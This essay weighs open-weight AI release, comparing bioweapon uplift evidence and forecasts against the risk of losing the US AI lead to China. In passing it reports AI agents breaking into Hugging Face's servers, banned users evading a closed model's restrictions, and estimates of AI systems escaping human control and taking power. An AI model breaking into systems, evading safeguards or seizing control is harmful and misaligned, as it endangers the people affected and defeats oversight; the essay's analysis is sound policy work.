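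Publishing a model that would teach a novice to make a biological weapon would make an attack more likely, and there is no equally good reason to think that withholding it would give the novice the same help. A delay that would let a rival overtake is also a reason for concern, with no obvious opposite concern to offset it. Whether a given model or delay would have these effects depends on the evidence. If it would, the other side cannot dismiss the danger just by imagining a way it could have the opposite effect.

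Some extensions of both arguments are closer to the mugger's promises. Suppose someone claims that publishing one model this March will decide which government rules the world in 500 years. We can just as easily imagine that withholding the model would have the same result, and nobody has evidence to favour either story. The two possibilities probably cancel out, at least until someone finds a reason to favour one of them.

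Rendall similarly distinguishes disasters with a well-supported causal mechanism from those that are only imaginable. For most actions, he writes, we have no more reason to fear acting than to fear abstaining. Climate change is different because both theory and evidence indicate that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. He borrows the philosopher Hans Jonas's requirement that a feared disaster be "well-grounded" and more than a fantasy.

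Rendall doubts, however, that fanciful possibilities cancel out exactly. Television signals might attract aliens, who might destroy the earth or save it from something else, and it would be odd if the two probabilities were identical. He thinks that without better information it is rational to use even a vague hunch. He also thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was reasonable to take seriously the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million. Compton's fear is a better reason for caution than a hunch about aliens, because it concerned a physical process that scientists could study. If every hunch counted, advocates could always support their case by thinking of another.

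### When nobody can tell which catastrophe is likelier

After rejecting the ambitious many-gods objection, Duncan defends a "modest" one. He agrees that the wager fails only if a god who saves atheists is about as likely as the Christian god, and he argues that nobody can tell which is likelier. There is some scriptural evidence for the Christian god, although Duncan considers it very weak. The god who saves atheists has a moral advantage, because a good god who provided too little evidence of his existence would be more likely to reward people for respecting that lack of evidence than to exclude them for it. Duncan thinks both gods are so improbable that any difference in their probabilities is a tiny fraction of a percentage point. People cannot weigh scripture against morality that precisely, so the wager gives them no guidance.

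The two arguments may reach a real stalemate over many individual decisions about AI. Withholding one model might reduce the chance of a pandemic by a hundredth of a percentage point and increase the chance of losing the lead by a similar amount. When estimates are that small and doubtful, the error could easily be larger than the effect. But someone could establish a stalemate only by examining the evidence on both sides, not just by noting that both predict a catastrophe. A stalemate over one model also wouldn't extend to every other decision, since the next model might be far more dangerous or the next restriction far longer.

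More information can also end this kind of stalemate, and Rendall points out that looking for it is sometimes the choice with the highest expected value. Unlike Pascal's question of which god exists, parts of both arguments can be tested. A company can test whether its model helps novices with laboratory work, and a government can find out whether foreign customers switch suppliers after a restriction.

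If the two catastrophes balanced exactly, policy would still make a difference, because the smaller advantages and disadvantages would decide the matter. In Duncan's calculation, the everyday benefits of belief or disbelief are negligible beside salvation, but they would be all that remained if the competing gods were equally likely. For open-weight models, the smaller advantages include the economic benefits that the open letter of July 2026 relied on, and the disadvantages include ordinary crime, so an exact balance would suit the companies that signed the letter.

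### Does precaution forbid every option?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made an objection like Manson's to the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he was criticising a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. Because regulation also creates possible risks, the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating, and anyone who followed it would be paralysed.

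John Graham and Jonathan Wiener examined the practical side of this problem in their book *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They called the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger that the policy creates or increases a "countervailing risk". A medicine that relieves a headache may upset the stomach, and a sensible doctor considers both. For someone who wants to withhold a model, biological attack is the target risk and a lost lead is a countervailing risk. For someone who wants to publish it, the labels are reversed. The labels depend on which policy a person starts from, so they don't show which risk is larger.

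Alan Randall, whose reply the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that Sunstein's charge rests on the hidden assumptions that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and historical cases suggest that the two risks are often unequal. For example, by the time researchers had proved the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

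The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge of paralysis with a consistency requirement, under which the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a remedy must not also forbid it. If a merely imaginable disaster is enough to condemn fossil fuels, then Manson's story about nuclear war is enough to condemn cutting them, and that version of the principle contradicts itself. If only scientifically plausible harms count, the climate danger still qualifies and the nuclear war probably does not, so the principle can recommend cutting fossil fuels without contradiction.

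Consistency does not guarantee an answer. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would use it only when people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, the possible outcomes are realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon applies maximin to climate policy. She calls the worst result of taking precautions "Unnecessary Expenditure" and the worst result of not taking them "Methane Nightmare", which could make survival on earth very difficult or impossible.

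People who make the biological-catastrophe argument usually see their choice the way McKinnon does, while people who make the lost-lead argument deny that caution is so safe. If the second group is right that caution could realistically lead to lasting Chinese superiority, and that this would be unacceptable, then no option is safe and Gardiner's conditions do not hold. Choosing then requires comparing how likely and how bad the two outcomes are.

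A comparative form of precaution rules out an option if it is more likely to end in catastrophe than the alternative, and rules out neither if the two are equally likely to do so. Stewart (2024) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that even this rule conflicts with the norm that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two policies carry the same risk of a pandemic, but one is less likely to cause a recession. The norm requires choosing that one, while the rule permits either. The rule also treats all catastrophes alike, which would be a serious defect in a dispute over whether a pandemic or a lost lead is worse.

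### What each side has to show

Anyone who argues from a possible catastrophe should be able to list the steps that lead to it from the policy in question. In the biological-catastrophe argument, a published model must give someone important help, that person must attempt an attack, and the attempt must produce a working weapon that spreads disease widely. In the lost-lead argument, caution must delay American developers long enough for China to overtake them, China must turn its lead into military or political power, and the United States must be unable to recover. Once the steps are listed, two people can see where they disagree.

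Each step then needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the others. A test in which a model helps novices in a laboratory does not measure how many people want to start a pandemic, and a narrow gap on model benchmarks does not show whether China could use a small lead to dominate other countries. If a story has four steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 6%. Adding detail cannot make a story more probable, even if it makes it more vivid. But several routes may lead to the same catastrophe, so showing that one route is unlikely does not show that the catastrophe is unlikely.

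Turner and Hartzell call the question of how much evidence is enough to invoke the principle the threshold problem. If the threshold is too low, every imaginable harm qualifies, and if it is too high, the principle is useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. They do not find a clear answer, and there may not be one. But the same threshold has to apply to both catastrophes, or the choice of threshold will decide the dispute before anyone has looked at the evidence.

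Both sides can easily break this rule. Zuckerberg wants to adjust his approach to biological risk if harmful examples begin to appear. By that standard, he should also wait for an example of a country losing its lead through a month's delay before he treats such a delay as a significant danger. Advocates of caution sometimes argue that a developer should withhold any model it cannot prove safe. But nobody can prove that the American lead would survive withholding the model, so the same standard would also justify publishing it.

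The two claims can be held to the same standard of proof even though the evidence for them differs in kind. Researchers can measure whether a model helps people with laboratory work. They cannot run an experiment on the balance of power between two countries, but they can study how long earlier technological leads lasted and what countries gained from them. Neither an AI-enabled pandemic nor permanent dominance through AI has happened, so anyone who dismisses one as unprecedented has to dismiss the other too.

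## How strong is the case that open models could lead to a biological catastrophe?

An open-weight model could contribute to a biological catastrophe only if five things happened:

1. Someone wanted to kill a very large number of people.
2. The model gave that person real uplift.
3. The practical work succeeded.
4. The resulting agent spread widely.
5. Defences failed to stop the attack or contain the outbreak.

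Researchers have tested whether models help beginners in a laboratory, which provides evidence about uplift and practical success. For intent, spread and defence, they rely on a few past cases and expert judgement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as nascent, and often speculative or limited in their methods. The evidence has improved since then, but mostly on uplift and practical success.

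### How many people would try?

Very few terrorists seem to want as many deaths as possible. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage with few resources. A commenter on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) recalled that the contest produced plenty of plots that needed no biological weapon, and added that real terrorists do not seem to attack that way. Greenblatt agrees that the shortage of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially. But the probability he estimates is small, and a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to account for it. He also fears that if an early attack got a lot of attention, other people might copy it, as they copy mass shootings in the United States.

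The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made several failed attempts to produce biological agents, then gave up and made the nerve gas sarin instead. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the cult to illustrate how much depends on an attacker's persistence. He studied lone attackers and very small groups, and he estimates that about three in every 100 million science graduates would try to make a virus in a given year. He thinks about 8% of those who put in a month's work would still be trying after a year. There is little direct evidence for this figure, so he based it on bomb plots, a handful of biological cases and a survey, then checked it against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

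### Do AI models help beginners in the laboratory?

Experts have long disagreed about how much hands-on skill a biological attack would take. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their specialty. Others thought most novices could do it with online resources. The first group points out that new students need months to carry out procedures, even under supervision. The second group replies that many famous examples of scarce skill date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the work has become simpler since.

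A randomised trial has now tested part of this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Neither group was taught how to do the work. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type used in gene therapy.

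Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at these tasks.

The AI group did better on some other measures. About 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in that chance to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

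The small number of successes severely limits what the trial shows. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both were much lower. At the success rate they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models tested are also out of date. Participants began with those available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models improve and people get better at using them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so many probably got less help than they could have.

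Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, had nothing to hide, and did not have to combine their separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions. Righetti thinks most would-be attackers would give up within a few months, but that those who persist for a year or more account for most of a science graduate's present chance of success. The trial was too short to test that kind of persistence.

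The companies' safety filters were switched off for the trial, so it gives some idea of what a novice could get from an open-weight model of similar ability with its refusals removed. Automated laboratories may eventually matter more than advice from models. *Risky Business*, a survey of trends by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that they are lowering the barriers to experiments and removing the need for years of hands-on training. If so, a novice's lack of practical skill would offer less protection, and the laboratories' operators would have to notice dangerous requests.

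Most forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists know the work best, but their median forecast of 40% was the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the procedures were to learn.

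### What Anthropic found in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections to keep the model from helping with biological and other weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons to people with a basic technical education.

By September 2026 Anthropic was also worried about skilled users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the company can no longer give that assurance for its newest models. This is weaker evidence of danger than a test showing that the models can provide such help.

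The same publication describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted the researcher to the company's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller spent about an hour using the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a grant application on viruses related to smallpox.

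All five cases involved working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm or that an attack is imminent. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about amateurs who want to cause a pandemic. They do show that people doing sensitive research go to some trouble to use the best American models, which suggests they find the models useful.

Anthropic could discover these cases partly because Claude is a closed model, as CBS News points out. But users can evade a closed model's restrictions. One group that Anthropic banned regained access within days and built a service that used more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users and keep some records of use. That may be right, though the policy also suits Anthropic's business.

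### Would an agent spread, and would defences hold?

Natural pandemics prove that a virus can kill millions of people across the world, but not that an amateur's copy of a known virus would. That has never happened, so Righetti's estimates are judgements. He puts the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic at about 20% (range 10% to 40%), and he expects such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people (range 100,000 to 10 million).

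He treats the discovery of viruses with epidemic potential as a separate barrier. If future AI removed that barrier and also helped with laboratory work and planning, his estimate of expected deaths would more than triple.

Defences can stop or limit an attack at several points. DNA suppliers can refuse a suspicious order, the police can discover a plot, and health authorities can isolate patients and vaccinate everyone else. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders, with proper checks on customers, could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, but he does not think it would be enough once AI could substantially help develop new biological weapons.

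### How likely is a catastrophe in a given year?

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments.

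Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5% once AI had reached that level. But Parry and colleagues later questioned a different panel, whose median estimate for a similar outbreak was 0.3%, falling to 0.2% after its members learned the results of the laboratory trial. Specialists seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests and overestimated how much beginners could do with it.

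The institute also asked about safeguards, in a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. Those safeguards included a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, protections against tricking models into giving dangerous answers, and a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply if developers publish such models and rely on screening alone.

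| | What the estimate covers | Without the assumed AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting Research Institute** | A human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists in a test |
| **Parry and colleagues** | An outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if AI makes beginners five times as successful |
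| **Righetti** | An epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| **Greenblatt** | A pandemic about as deadly as COVID-19, per year | Not given | Open models add somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points |

The similarity of these numbers is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent and estimated the same effect. Righetti used the institute's survey as one of his sources, and he is also a senior author of the laboratory trial. Only Greenblatt estimates the effect of publishing weights. The others estimate the effect of AI that is good at biology, and some of that effect would occur even if every such model stayed closed, because people could trick closed models or evade a ban.

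Righetti's 1.0% also applies to a scenario with much more uplift than anyone has measured. In that scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks.

His figures do help answer the objection that few terrorists want mass death, because even very few potential bioterrorists could create a 1% annual risk. If one attack in five causes an epidemic, that risk requires only about one serious attack every 20 years. His baseline of 0.15% requires one roughly every 130 years.

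Another reason for doubt is that no biological attack with mass casualties followed earlier warnings. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. In December 2008, the US Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism predicted that, unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

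This is a good reason to distrust experts who call an attack probable. It is much weaker evidence against an estimate of 1% a year, because at that rate five years would pass without an attack about 95% of the time. Those years also came before AI could help a novice much. The commission's defenders could add that its forecast was conditional, but a warning that counts as correct whether or not an attack happens is not very informative.

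### How does Greenblatt reach 100,000 deaths a year?

Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. That average comes from rare years with millions of deaths, since nearly all years would have none. He compares a world with such open models to one in which nobody has published any and companies guard their closed models well. One more release would add far fewer deaths if someone else would probably release a similar model anyway.

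He says that most of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the annual chance of such pandemics by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Those two numbers do not produce his total:

0.1% × 30 million deaths = 30,000 deaths a year

Pandemics of that size would cause an expected 100,000 deaths a year if the added chance of one were about 0.33% a year, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". The added chance could stay at 0.1% a year if the average pandemic killed 100 million people.

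Greenblatt does not show his calculation, but he says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases make up much of the average. This could explain the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that open models add a 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people and a 0.02% annual chance of one that kills 350 million. The first adds 30,000 expected deaths a year and the second adds 70,000, even though it is five times less likely. Greenblatt's worry that one attack would inspire others could also raise the total.

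Most of the 100,000 may therefore depend on pandemics much worse than COVID-19 or on waves of imitation, for which the evidence is even thinner. Righetti's assumptions give about 12,000 additional deaths a year. He assumes a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but his typical epidemic kills less than a tenth as many people as Greenblatt counts for COVID-19. His range for total deaths with capable AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so Greenblatt's figure is high but not outlandish.

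Greenblatt also values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which makes 100,000 deaths equivalent to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, publishing the weights would have to increase economic output by 0.1% to 1% more than releasing the same model in closed form. He doubts that it would. If biological deaths and ordinary economic benefits were all that mattered, he would consider publication harmful.

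### Could a different danger still favour release?

Greenblatt still thinks that publishing these models is probably better on balance, because he is even more worried about loss of control, in which highly capable AI systems escape human control and take power for themselves. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and thinks takeover and other AI dangers might kill 20% of humanity in expectation.

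Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model and examine its internal workings, which could help them learn to control later systems. Greenblatt also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, and so more willing to take precautions.

About eight billion people are alive, so 20% of humanity is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times his annual estimate for biological attacks. If publishing the weights reduced that larger danger by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many expected deaths as a year of open access would cause.

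The conclusion is fragile, because by the same calculation open weights would do harm on both counts if they increased the larger danger by one part in 16,000. Greenblatt admits that open weights might help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. One commenter suggested that North Korea, which probably could not build an advanced model from scratch, could adapt a published one. Nobody can measure such small effects on the chance of an AI takeover, so the argument is close to the stalemate Duncan described between two very improbable gods.

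Another commenter doubted the research benefit because safety researchers had, he wrote, hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep the large ones closed without losing much research. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use fairly large open models and would probably move to bigger ones. He accepts that the case for publication would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

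His advice is more cautious than his calculation. He would not campaign for the release of such models, since it would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he also does not want people who worry mainly about loss of control to campaign against release. He would probably consider open release harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help.

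### Do open models help defenders as much in biology as in software?

A software incident provides a good example of the July 2026 letter's claim that defenders need strong models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The models' safety filters blocked the work as though it were an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

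The comparison with biology depends partly on how fast each side can act.

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparing an attack** | A hacker can test an exploit in minutes | An attacker needs weeks or months of laboratory work |
| **Designing a remedy** | Often hours or days | Possibly days or weeks for a first vaccine design |
| **Delivering the remedy** | Users download an update | Companies must test and make a vaccine, and staff must inject it |

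Biological work is slow, which helps defenders before an attack but hurts them once a contagious virus has been released. An attacker who spends months acquiring materials and repeating failed experiments gives suppliers and the police more chances to notice. After a release, if 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, more than 100,000 will be infected ten weeks later. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and companies soon had candidate vaccines, but most people had to wait until 2021 for an injection. A better AI model might shorten the design stage, but it would do much less to speed up safety trials or factory construction.

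A freely available model can help millions of software defenders, because anyone who runs a website may need to repair it. But the people who develop vaccines, screen DNA orders and track outbreaks mostly work for organisations that an AI developer can identify, so the developer could give them access to a closed model without giving the same help to everyone else.

Vetted access would not reach all of them. A laboratory in a country that American companies don't serve might have only open models, and filters that block dangerous work can also block a vaccine researcher. A developer could instead publish a model after removing dangerous virology from its training data. Greenblatt guesses that this might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be, because a would-be terrorist would have to restore that knowledge to the model. A scientist who needed it to develop a vaccine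 would face the same difficulty.

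## Would losing the AI lead be a catastrophe?

A country can lose its lead in an important technology without a catastrophe. American engineers built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Chinese companies now make most of the world's solar panels. The United States lost factories, jobs and some influence over the world's energy supply, but it did not lose a war or its form of government. Anyone who expects a catastrophe from a lost AI lead has to explain why AI would be different.

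The explanation has four steps:

1. China overtakes the United States in AI.
2. China's lead lasts.
3. The lead turns into military or political superiority.
4. China uses that superiority catastrophically.

Researchers can roughly measure how close China is to overtaking, and they publish new figures every few months. Evidence for the later steps of the argument comes from history, analogy and theories about machines that nobody has built.

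### Ordinary losses and catastrophic ones

| Loss | What it might look like | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Market share** | Hospitals in Brazil buy Chinese AI instead of American | Good: a better or cheaper product can win them back |
| **Standards** | Chinese companies write technical rules that everyone's products must follow | Fair, but slow |
| **Influence** | Governments that rely on Chinese AI avoid criticising Beijing | Fair, but slow |
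| **Defeat in war** | Hacking and AI-guided weapons disable American forces in a war over Taiwan | Uncertain |
| **Lasting repression** | Rulers use AI to find and crush all opposition | Poor |
| **Permanent dominance** | One government can disarm every other | None |

Losing the AI lead could compare with a pandemic only if it led to defeat, lasting repression or a rival's permanent dominance. Losing customers, influence or control over standards is an ordinary setback between rivals.

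Advocates often use evidence about ordinary losses to support claims about catastrophic ones. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, for example, it showed that a Chinese company could build a model good enough to take customers from American companies. That is almost no evidence about whether the Chinese army could find American submarines. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, treats the contests over military, intelligence and commercial uses, and over adoption by other countries, as one race. Anthropic hopes that democracies will have a "commanding lead" by 2028. It wants to restrict China's access to chips, disrupt distillation and speed up adoption in democracies. These measures would affect three different kinds of lead.

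Ordinary losses could contribute to catastrophic ones, because revenue pays for the data centres that train the models an army might use. But a government can also pay for military AI when its companies are losing customers, so anyone who makes this argument has to show how much commercial success matters to military power.

Repression inside China may not depend on the American lead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei says he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. Releasing an American model a month earlier does little for a dissident in Shanghai. The lead matters more to people outside China, if it stops Beijing from extending its rule to them.

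### How large is the American lead?

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score, then measures how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 150.0 in August 2025 and 153.5 that November. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, which put it about five months behind. The scores are imprecise, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, a much higher-scoring model that OpenAI released three days later.

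Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Both estimates predate Kimi K3. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks may understate the true gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. The gap could also be smaller than measured, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Interconnects adds that the standard tests use simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

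In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The UK government's AI Security Institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

America's advantage in computing power is probably larger. Elly Rostoum, in an August 2026 article for the think tank CEPA, argues that the two countries' models are nearly equal and that computing power will very likely decide who wins. She writes that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can, but gives no number. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset, and China had 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and the count is now old.

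| Meaning of "lead" | Best available measure | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **General capability** | Open models about four months behind closed ones | Closed developers, chiefly American |
| **Hacking capability** | Open models about four to seven months behind | Closed developers, chiefly American |
| **Computing power** | Roughly 75% to 15% in a partial count from 2025 | United States |
| **Adoption** | No single agreed measure | Disputed |
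| **Military use** | Mostly secret | Unknown |

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and America. Epoch's data include closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and it scored nine points lower than GPT-5, a difference between two models from the same American company.

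In Epoch's spring data, the two gaps were similar because the highest-scoring Chinese model was open. They could diverge quickly if Moonshot kept its next model closed or Meta published one of the best models in the world. Neither gap accounts for any model a government has trained in secret.

A steady lag is also weak evidence that China will overtake. Distillation and published research help a follower catch up, but help much less once there is nobody ahead to copy. But China has other ways to get ahead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected China to build more power stations and data centres than America and to steal American methods. He noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

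### How a lead could become permanent power

Aschenbrenner agrees that a country can fall behind in one technology, such as stealth aircraft, and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, would be an exception. He imagines that billions of automated scientists and engineers, working on weapons day and night, might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

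He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs and better sensors. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 lives and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 lives and more than 3,000 tanks.

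Nuclear weapons would normally prevent such a one-sided war, because even a losing country could destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that protection. Better sensors might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

Amodei explains how such a state might stay in power. Today's dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and armed drones would remove that check. A ruler could also use AI to search a whole population's messages for signs of disloyalty, produce propaganda for each citizen and get advice on strategy. If only one country's army controlled AI of this kind, he expects other countries to be as helpless as mice at war with humans, and the result could be a "global totalitarian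 dictatorship".

The economist Bryan Caplan considered how long a totalitarian government could last in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical successors took over, who could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan feared that new technology would help rulers choose loyal successors or live much longer, and that under a world government there would be no freer countries for rulers to envy or fear. An army of obedient machines would also remove the threat of a military coup.

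This account of how a loss could be permanent is coherent and much more specific than the claim that the loser of a race cannot run it again. But it depends heavily on superintelligence, because a Chinese model slightly better than America's at programming would not make China's police obey every order.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but he also worries about democratic governments and AI companies. AI needs so few operators that a president could use it to get around the officials who would normally refuse an illegal order. An American lead therefore protects against dictatorship by the Chinese Communist Party, but it may open a route to dictatorship in the United States.

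### Would a lead of months be enough?

Aschenbrenner's own figures make a short lead look less dangerous than the Gulf War comparison suggests. If AI packs a century of progress into ten years, each year of lead equals about ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq, but a four-month lead would equal only a little over three years of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between an army's current equipment and its next upgrade.

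He answers that progress might speed up far more than that. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, AI could go from about as capable as people to much more capable within a few months, and the better system might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone. That is possible, but the argument then depends on a sudden jump in capability, and we cannot tell from today's measured gap whether one will happen.

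The Gulf War also shows that a country with military superiority may not use it for conquest. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could have marched on Baghdad, but it freed Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe. Neither case is very reassuring about China, since a different government might have behaved differently and the United States had few bombs in 1949. But anyone who claims that superiority would lead to permanent rule has to give reasons to expect a government to use it that way.

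The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. He argues that a threatened country could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who report his argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also cite analysts who think spies would make any lead short-lived. They are unsure themselves, and compare people speculating about a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

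Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, objects that inventing a technology first has rarely decided which country became most powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power through slow adoption across many industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because it trained many engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing widely. Japan led in important areas of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States was better at using computers across its economy.

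If AI follows this pattern, the winner will be the country whose hospitals, factories and army use AI well over several decades. Publishing a laboratory's best model two months late would hardly affect that, while a shortage of trained engineers could be serious. Under Ding's argument, losing the lead could still be harmful, because China could adopt AI more successfully. But that would take years and people would see it coming, so the United States would have time to respond.

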